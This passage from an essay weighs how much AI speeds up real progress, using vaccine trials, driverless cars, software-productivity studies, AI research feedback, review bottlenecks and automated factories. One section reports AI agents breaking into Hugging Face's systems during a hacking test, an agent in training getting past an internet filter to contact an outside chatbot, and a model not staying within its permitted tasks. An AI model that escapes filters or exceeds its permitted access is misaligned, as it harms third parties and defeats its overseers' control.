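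*Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that fast adopters will drive out cautious ones. The fast adopters could be new companies, countries with few rules, or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. This competition could have a large effect, but it takes time. If fast adopters start with 1% of a market and their sales grow by 50% a year relative to everyone else's, they need about 11 years to reach half the market. If their relative sales double every year, they need between six and seven. Competition also has less effect where a company needs permission to sell anything, since a hospital cannot lose many patients to an unlicensed rival.

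Governments compete too, and Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that countries would have strong reasons to repeal restrictions on AI. A country that approved useful drugs sooner would put pressure on its neighbours, though they might also wait and learn from its mistakes.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the most sweeping reply, predicting that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that calculations about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design does not remove outside bottlenecks, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself. The disagreement is partly about how much institutional delay a much cleverer system could avoid. The fastest vaccine projects in history give some idea of the answer.

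### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was released.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
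| Making the first batch for human trials | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | 7.3% |
| Checking the batch, getting permission, first injection | 7 February to 16 March | 38 | 11.1% |
| Early trials and preparation for the large trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 38.9% |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | 36.8% |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5.3% |

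Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Designing the vaccine took two days, so a computer that did it instantly would have saved 0.6% of the total time. Even if everything before the first injection had taken no time, the saving would have been 19%.

The two-day figure is a little misleading, because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and working out how to deliver this type of vaccine. Better AI might have shortened those years, so it could help much more with a disease for which nobody has done the preparatory work.

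Institutions saved far more time on Covid-19 vaccines than designing them faster could have. New vaccines often take about ten years, and the previous record was roughly four, for the mumps vaccine licensed in the United States in 1967. In 2020 the American government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and it protected the makers from most lawsuits. Moderna prepared later trials while earlier ones were still running. The FDA used its emergency powers to let people have Moderna's vaccine 13 months before granting full approval on 31 January 2022.

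The FDA still required the large trial. *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden et al., 2021) reports that about 30,000 people took part, half of whom received the vaccine in two doses 28 days apart. The main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so nobody could contribute a case in the first 42 days. Then the researchers had to wait for people to fall ill. There were 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. With half as many infections in the population, the researchers would have waited about twice as long for the same number of cases.

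The FDA also wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the participants, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. A trial of this size can rule out common dangers but not rare ones. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 5,000. Doctors recognised that the vaccine can cause a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received it.

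Many people also died during the wait, and the American death toll from COVID-19 had passed 300,000 by the time of the authorisation. Some scientists had proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which would have produced cases much sooner. British researchers began infecting volunteers in 2021 to study the disease. A vaccine trial of this kind would have used young, healthy people and revealed less about the old, who were in most danger. But part of the delay was still an ethical choice that institutions could have made differently.

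### Decades of biology in five to ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems that are too complex to predict, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. For example, cells take time to grow no matter who runs the experiment, and patients have to consent. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not the laws of physics.

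He uses the COVID vaccines as evidence for his forecast. In his view, clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or uncertain effects, and a drug that works very well is much easier to test. In a simple trial that compares averages, the number of patients required is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect relative to the variation between patients, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many patients. Moderna's trial had clear evidence that the vaccine worked after 95 COVID cases, 90 of them in the placebo group.

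Better design can also reduce failures. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. The 0.6% in the vaccine case leaves out this benefit because that vaccine candidate succeeded.

Amodei thinks his forecast allows for delays of about a year per drug if scientists test many drugs in parallel and need only a few attempts. At that speed, scientists could complete ten rounds in ten years, learning from one drug before designing the next. If each round took ten years, as is common now, they would have time for only one. His forecast for treatments therefore depends on drug development routinely moving at close to the pace it reached during the pandemic.

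Clinical trials will be difficult to shorten for many diseases. COVID-19 vaccines could be tested within months because people were catching the virus quickly, but a drug to prevent dementia may have to act for years before its effect can be measured. Recruiting more patients does not shorten those years. Regulators can accept an earlier sign, such as a change in a blood test or brain scan, but that sign is useful only if it predicts who will become ill. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from the brain, despite conflicting evidence about whether it helped patients, and its maker abandoned it in 2024.

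Ten times as many trials would also need many more patients, hospitals and reviewers than one emergency project did. A tenfold rise in biological discoveries is therefore more plausible than a tenfold rise in the treatments people can get. The forecast's five to ten years start when AI outperforms leading scientists across most fields, so that period has barely begun, if at all.

### Waste, safety and consent

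One way to judge a delay is by whether people learn or agree on something during it that they need for the decision. The months of the vaccine trial passed this test. The delay in modernising American air traffic control, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, does not, because the system still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are well known.

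Skipping a useful delay can also waste time. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a program from the software company Epic for warning hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Independent testing beforehand would have delayed the program but saved doctors time.

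Driverless cars have needed safety evidence and public consent. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. *Lab vs. Life* noted that Waymo's passengers still could not use freeways, but the company began offering freeway trips in several cities in November 2025. By February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

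Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long the evidence could take to collect. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of no fatal accident in n million miles would be

e^(−0.0109n)

A fleet of self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and 2,500 cars would need six months. But someone would have to allow the larger fleet on the road before the evidence was complete.

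Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If that result holds up, each further year of unnecessary delay leads to avoidable deaths.

A good average record may not be enough to keep the public's trust. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following year. The suspension allowed time for an investigation, but better driving software alone could not have repaired the company's relations with its regulator.

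In 2026 a pause on approvals held up data centres that wanted to connect to the Texas grid. To protect other customers from blackouts, engineers have to study whether power lines can carry each large new load, and each approval changes how much capacity is left for the next customer. But developers sometimes apply at several sites for a single data centre, so engineers waste time studying projects that nobody will build. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to disclose these duplicate requests. Better software could speed up the studies, but not the building of new lines.

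Regulators can also be too slow for their own rules. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. A new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

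The postponement lets companies introduce such systems with fewer obligations, so it may speed up adoption. It also prolongs uncertainty about what the law will eventually require, which may lead cautious buyers to wait. People who apply for jobs or loans will go longer without the law's protection.

### AI companies that slowed down

Delays in adoption do little to stop people from misusing AI. The journalist Derek Thompson largely accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow, but worries more about its dangers. In a May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker does not have to slowly change an organisation first. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what companies can release. During 2026, some companies chose to delay training and releases.

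During a test of hacking ability in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

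Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so such a pause has little effect on the pace of invention unless companies repeat it often. OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, testing and operation involving tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI set no date for resuming training and said it would do so only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

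These pauses do not look like bureaucratic waste, since the companies had found specific failures and no regulator had ordered them to stop. The companies may also have had commercial reasons to pause, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws. Whether the pauses improved safety depends on what the companies fixed, which outsiders cannot yet judge well.

Competition makes longer pauses harder. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. In September Amodei nevertheless called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,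 agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

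## Measured effects of AI on software and research

A new program doesn't need a clinical trial, an agreement with dockworkers or a factory, and copying it costs almost nothing. If digital copying and automation speed up technological change anywhere, they should do so in software and AI research, where the people who build AI tools are also among their heaviest users. So far, AI has increased the amount of code developers write much more than the number of programs they finish.

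### Single tasks

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in early randomised trials finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI tools. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that more realistic tasks took 19% longer with AI. In its trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

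That trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR had trouble updating it. In a follow-up that began later that year, developers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the work where AI helped most.

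In a May 2026 METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The tools had improved greatly by then, so a real gain is likely. But people in the first trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, so self-reports are weak evidence of how large the gain is.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

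Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude converted its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. He estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

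The work had several steps, which Sumner and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describe:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and turned the result into a guide for the agents.
2. The agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest in about two days. For each change, two other agents looked for mistakes without seeing the reasoning behind it.
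4. None of the code worked at first. Agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.
5. In the remaining days, they got Bun's commands to run and its tests to pass.

The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute and worked through the night, saving 798 sets of changes between 1 and 4 a.m. on 6 May. But the translation took only about two of the 11 days. If the agents had written the code instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

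The project suited AI agents unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had a set of tests with a million checks that worked in either language. A team building something new has to decide what the program should do and write the tests as well. Sumner also read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong, such as when agents sharing the same files disrupted one another's work early on.

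Sumner's account is self-reported, and he has an interest in Claude's success because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. There is some outside evidence that the Rust version works. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it running inside Anthropic's coding tool, on what he described as millions of devices. But about two months after the rewrite, Bun's developers had published it only as a test version.

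### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which other developers normally review before merging. He and colleagues studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

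At the company studied by He et al., the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. Some of this increase came from changes that affected the whole company, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods give increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

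In a study of one company by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and by much more over the following months. Better models arrived during those months, so the researchers could not tell whether experience or the new models caused the later increase. AI also raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the estimate for older projects is statistically uncertain. Electric motors similarly brought larger benefits in new factories than in old ones. However, the company's newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

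The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the target, but they do not measure the value of the additional code. The company placed no limit on AI use, and its spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month in less than a year, so firms with tighter budgets might gain less.

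### Where the gain goes

After a change is merged, it still has to become part of a program that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed these later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and measured the change about five to seven months after adoption.

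The table combines three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version that people can install.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
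| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These totals add effects measured on different groups of developers, so no single group showed the whole increase. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 29% among users of Claude Code, but had no clear effect among users of GitHub's or OpenAI's agents.

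Some of the apparent gap between the growth in lines of code and the growth in releases is due to the units. AI often writes longer code for the same function, so a 17.3-fold increase in lines overstates the increase in useful work. A release can also contain more features than before, so counting releases may understate the gain. But people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a version for users, and those steps have sped up less than writing code.

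Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, the restaurant formula from the growth models implies that unlimited code would raise the output of reviewed changes by 26%, if code and human review have equal weight and the amount of review stays fixed. If those changes then pass through a second stage of the same kind, such as preparing a release, final output would rise by only 10%.

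This supports the weak-link explanation but is not independent proof of it, because Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. Releases also rose gradually after developers adopted AI, so a longer study might find a larger effect.

Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces to see whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps grew sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users.

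Many of the extra apps may be poor. Good ones may also need time to find an audience, because people have limited attention for new software. The data cannot separate these explanations, and they leave out programs that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. AI could therefore have made useful business software cheaper without increasing app downloads.

The effect on programmers as a whole may also be much smaller than the effect on people who adopt the newest tools. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports an automated search for AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions in American Python code but raised total code contributions by only 3.6%. The data appeared in January 2026, too early to show the effect of that year's agents.

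### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies report much larger changes in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people are delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

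All these figures are self-reported. Humans still supervised Claude when it led the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since in the GitHub data they rose far more than releases did.

If AI had greatly accelerated AI research, one would expect AI systems to improve faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI systems in its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Anthropic's system card reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress either. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

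AI may have helped keep the pace steady, since ideas may be getting harder to find and progress might otherwise have slowed. Still, the steady pace shows that AI can take on a much larger share of the work without a similar rise in the rate of improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback from better AI to AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate without more researchers or computing power. As in the growth models, each improvement has to lead to a larger one in the next round. The calculation has three parts:

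1. The efficiency of training methods and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%.
2. Making training about 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 6.5 points.
3. One extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for the feedback to sustain itself.

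The actual increase is hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point, compounded. One extra point would then lead to a little over half a point in the next round. Each round would add less than the one before, but together they would roughly double the original improvement.

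The 9% estimate is probably too high as an average. It uses a self-reported gain, and staff productivity is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. But the average may hide a recent increase. If the fourfold gain had all come in the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight would be about 19% per point, enough for progress to accelerate. In a METR note (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

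The feedback could also be strong only where computers can score the results. An AI system might become much better at making training efficient without getting equally good at running a business or choosing a research question. In that case, AI research could accelerate while most of the economy changed little.

### Agents with a research question of their own

Agents already beat experts at some research tasks with a clear numerical goal, such as training a small language model faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a less defined job, answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, separate funds for computing, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original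 papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early, with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

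The agents repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later noticed. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of designing a better study, so lack of criticism was not the main problem. More computing time would not have helped agents that left their budget unspent, but better judgement about when to start again might have.

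This evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results when tested on one question, so the failure was not specific to Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. The study shows that in mid-2026, an AI that could do the engineering could still not necessarily produce a good paper.

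### Checking as a new bottleneck

If AI produces far more code and research, people may not be able to check it all. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the capacity to verify AI's work will become the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. Companies then have an incentive to use work that nobody has properly checked.

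Catalini and colleagues add that automation could leave fewer people able to check AI's work. Junior employees learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work may have fewer experts later. Using AI to check AI could give false confidence because both systems may miss the same mistakes. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how fast either cost is changing.

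The company studied by He and colleagues faced exactly this shortage. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by reviewing less by hand:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
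| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but neither measure would reveal a hidden security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The company kept human review from slowing it down by accepting less review, and the full consequences of that choice are not yet known.

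Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Among people who operated fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than others' before agents became common, at about 50%, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

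*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The increase per change is modest, but there are also many more changes.

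However, checking does not always take human time. Bun's tests could run a million checks on the new code without anyone reading it, which is a large part of why Sumner could use so much code so soon. People had to write those tests first, but could then reuse them with almost no extra work. Checking is therefore most likely to limit progress where nobody can specify in advance what a correct result looks like.

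On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If a specialist needed one week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years of work. Lean can check a formal proof far faster, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Mathematicians also have to decide which of the correct results are worth building on.

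## Factories and laboratories that run day and night

The agents that rewrote Bun worked through the night because software does not need sleep. Machine tools do not need it either, and factory owners have run them at night for much longer.

A machine that goes from running 40 hours a week to running all 168 would work 4.2 times as long only if it never stopped. If faults and repairs stop it 10% of the time, it would work 168 × 0.9 / 40, or about 3.8, times as long. Plants that already run more than one shift have less to gain. The table assumes that plants with idle hours do their repairs then.

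| Schedule before | Working hours a week | Gain from running continuously at 90% uptime |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, five days | 40 | 3.8 |
| Two shifts, five days | 80 | 1.9 |
| Three shifts, five days | 120 | 1.3 |
| Day and night, seven days | 151 after repairs | 1.0 |

Some industries got most of the gain from running day and night long ago. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford did so in the 1770s, with two sets of workers on 12-hour shifts. Ironmasters kept blast furnaces burning for months or years, because iron that solidifies inside a cooling furnace can ruin the furnace. Chip plants run all night because their equipment is too expensive to leave idle. Automating such plants can save the wages of the night shift, but it adds hardly any working hours.

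Running day and night raises a plant's output to a higher level but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. A one-shift plant that moved to continuous running over ten years would raise its output by about 14% a year, but only for those ten years. Its machines would also wear out sooner. One that lasts 40,000 working hours would need replacing after about 5 years instead of 19, which adds to the owner's costs but also means buying an improved model sooner.

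### Machine shops without a night shift

Unattended factories are more than forty years old. Cooper, in *Brother Robot*, described a $45 million plant near Mount Fuji in May 1981, where Fujitsu Fanuc used 30 robots to help make 350 robots a month. The staff were there for eight hours a day, and one employee watched the machines on video for the other sixteen.

Later that year, Hazelhurst's *Japan builds factory with no workers* described the Oguchi factory of Yamazaki, a machine-tool maker. Six people worked each of the first two shifts, and the plant ran unstaffed for eight hours from midnight. The company said that a conventional factory would need 250 workers on each shift. If so, Yamazaki needed only about a fortieth of the staff, while the unstaffed shift lengthened the working day only from 16 hours to 24. But Yamazaki was selling such factories for about $20 million each, so it had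 a reason to impress visitors.

Yamazaki's American company, Mazak, ran its Kentucky plant the same way in the mid-1980s, though people still did the intricate jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*, the machines tried to correct faults themselves and shut down for the night if they couldn't.

Shutting down at the first serious fault makes reliability very important. Suppose that such faults occur at random, on average once every m hours. In an unattended period of T hours, the plant then runs for an average of

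m · (1 − e^(−T/m)) hours

| Average time between faults | Running time in an 8-hour night | In a 64-hour weekend | In 30 days (720 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 hours | 7.7 | 47 | 100 |
| 1,000 hours | 8.0 | 62 | 513 |

A fairly unreliable plant can run unattended for most of a night, but a month requires machines that rarely fail and a large supply of material within reach of the robots. *Direct input and output system* describes the storage and handling equipment in Fanuc's system for 720 hours of unattended production.

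FANUC still divides its work between machines and people. According to its *Introduction of Factories*, machining can continue without staff through nights and weekends, and robots fully assemble one electronic component. Elsewhere, workers assemble heavy parts and precision spindles alongside robots.

According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the company automated the cutting, bending, welding and painting of metal cabinets in 2000, but small stoppages and clumsy handling of parts held back the first building. A second building, in 2011, had a better layout and robots with built-in cameras. A third, in 2016, raised capacity by 25%, and in 2022 engineers rebuilt the first so that it could produce 40% more than the third. The rebuilt plant could therefore produce 75% more than the 2011 one, a gain of about 5% a year. Some of the gain came from extra cutting machines, and the rest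 came from engineers finding and redesigning the slowest steps, which took years even in a plant that hardly needed operators.

### Dark factories in China

Chinese companies often call an unattended plant a "dark factory", because machines can work without lights. In *Visiting a "Dark Factory"*, Wu and Hong (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, describe visiting one in Shenyang at ten at night. Driverless carts carried metal parts to more than a dozen large machines, where robot arms clamped them in place. Workers used to load the machines by hand, and each could look after two at most. A manager said production efficiency had risen by 50%. This is far below a factor of 3.8, perhaps because the plant already ran more than one shift. The factory's software also raises an alarm when it detects someone smoking, so people evidently still go in.

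At an Ansteel ore-processing plant, operators still run the whole process, but from a room two kilometres away. Wu and Hong also report that China has more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories and about 500 in the second-highest class. These labels cover many kinds of digital equipment, so the figures are not counts of unattended plants.

The phone maker Xiaomi runs the best-known dark factory, in Beijing's Changping district. It has 11 production lines, and New Atlas quotes Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as saying that "100% of the key processes are automated". People may still work in the other processes. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'* reports that Xiaomi began retraining assembly workers as robot technicians in 2024.

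Business Today's *'So much to learn from China!'* repeats the common claim that Xiaomi's factory can make a phone every second, but also gives its capacity as 10 million phones a year. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the true maximum is about one phone every three seconds. Both figures describe capacity, not actual output. Kuznetsov's *A Factory That Needs No Light* (2026) cites Xiaomi's claim that its lines are 70% more productive than the best of its contract factories. Xiaomi invested 2.4 billion yuan, about $36 for each phone the factory can make in a year. Without knowing what the contract factories cost, one cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from more expensive equipment.

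A BBC team found less automation at CRP Technology, a Chinese company that makes industrial robots. About 30 people assemble the robots with screwdrivers, drills and polishing tools, according to Sega's *In the Shadow of the Humanoid Robots*, a Bulgarian version of the BBC report. Nearby, four engineers are developing a robot they hope will help build other robots. So far it can make only simple repeated movements, such as scanning a code.

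Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots during the year, 59% of them in China. Since the total rose by only about 400,000, roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady growth of about 7% a year from 2026.

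People still far outnumber robots in manufacturing. Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, or about one for every 37, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*. China has more than two million robots but about 120 million manufacturing workers, the Romanian agency Mediafax reports in *"I Doze Off and the World Changes"*.

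### Self-driving laboratories

Experiments can also run at night if machines choose and perform them. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders, the kind of material that goes into batteries. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) described its first long run in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The researchers gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. For each one, the laboratory worked through a loop:

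1. **Choosing an experiment.** Programs trained on published recipes proposed the starting powders and an oven temperature.
2. **Making the sample.** Robots weighed and mixed the powders and heated them in a furnace.
3. **Measuring it.** Another robot ground up the cooled sample and put it in an X-ray machine. The way X-rays scatter depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software could estimate which compounds the sample contained.
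4. **Updating the model.** If less than half the sample was the target, the software used the reactions it had observed to choose a different recipe.

In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and its developers claimed to have made 41 of the 58 target compounds. Leeman and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined each sample and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

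Their main objection was to the measuring step. Many of the predicted compounds contained two metals, each with its own positions in the crystal. In a real sample the metals can share those positions at random, which often produces a known material. Its X-ray pattern can be so similar to the predicted compound's that automatic analysis misidentifies it. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened in two thirds of the claimed successes. The A-Lab's developers accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the run had still shown what an autonomous laboratory could do.

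The two sides dispute whether the laboratory made 2.4 new compounds a day or none, though they agree on the number of experiments. Running a robot all night speeds up discovery only if its measurements are good enough to identify new compounds.

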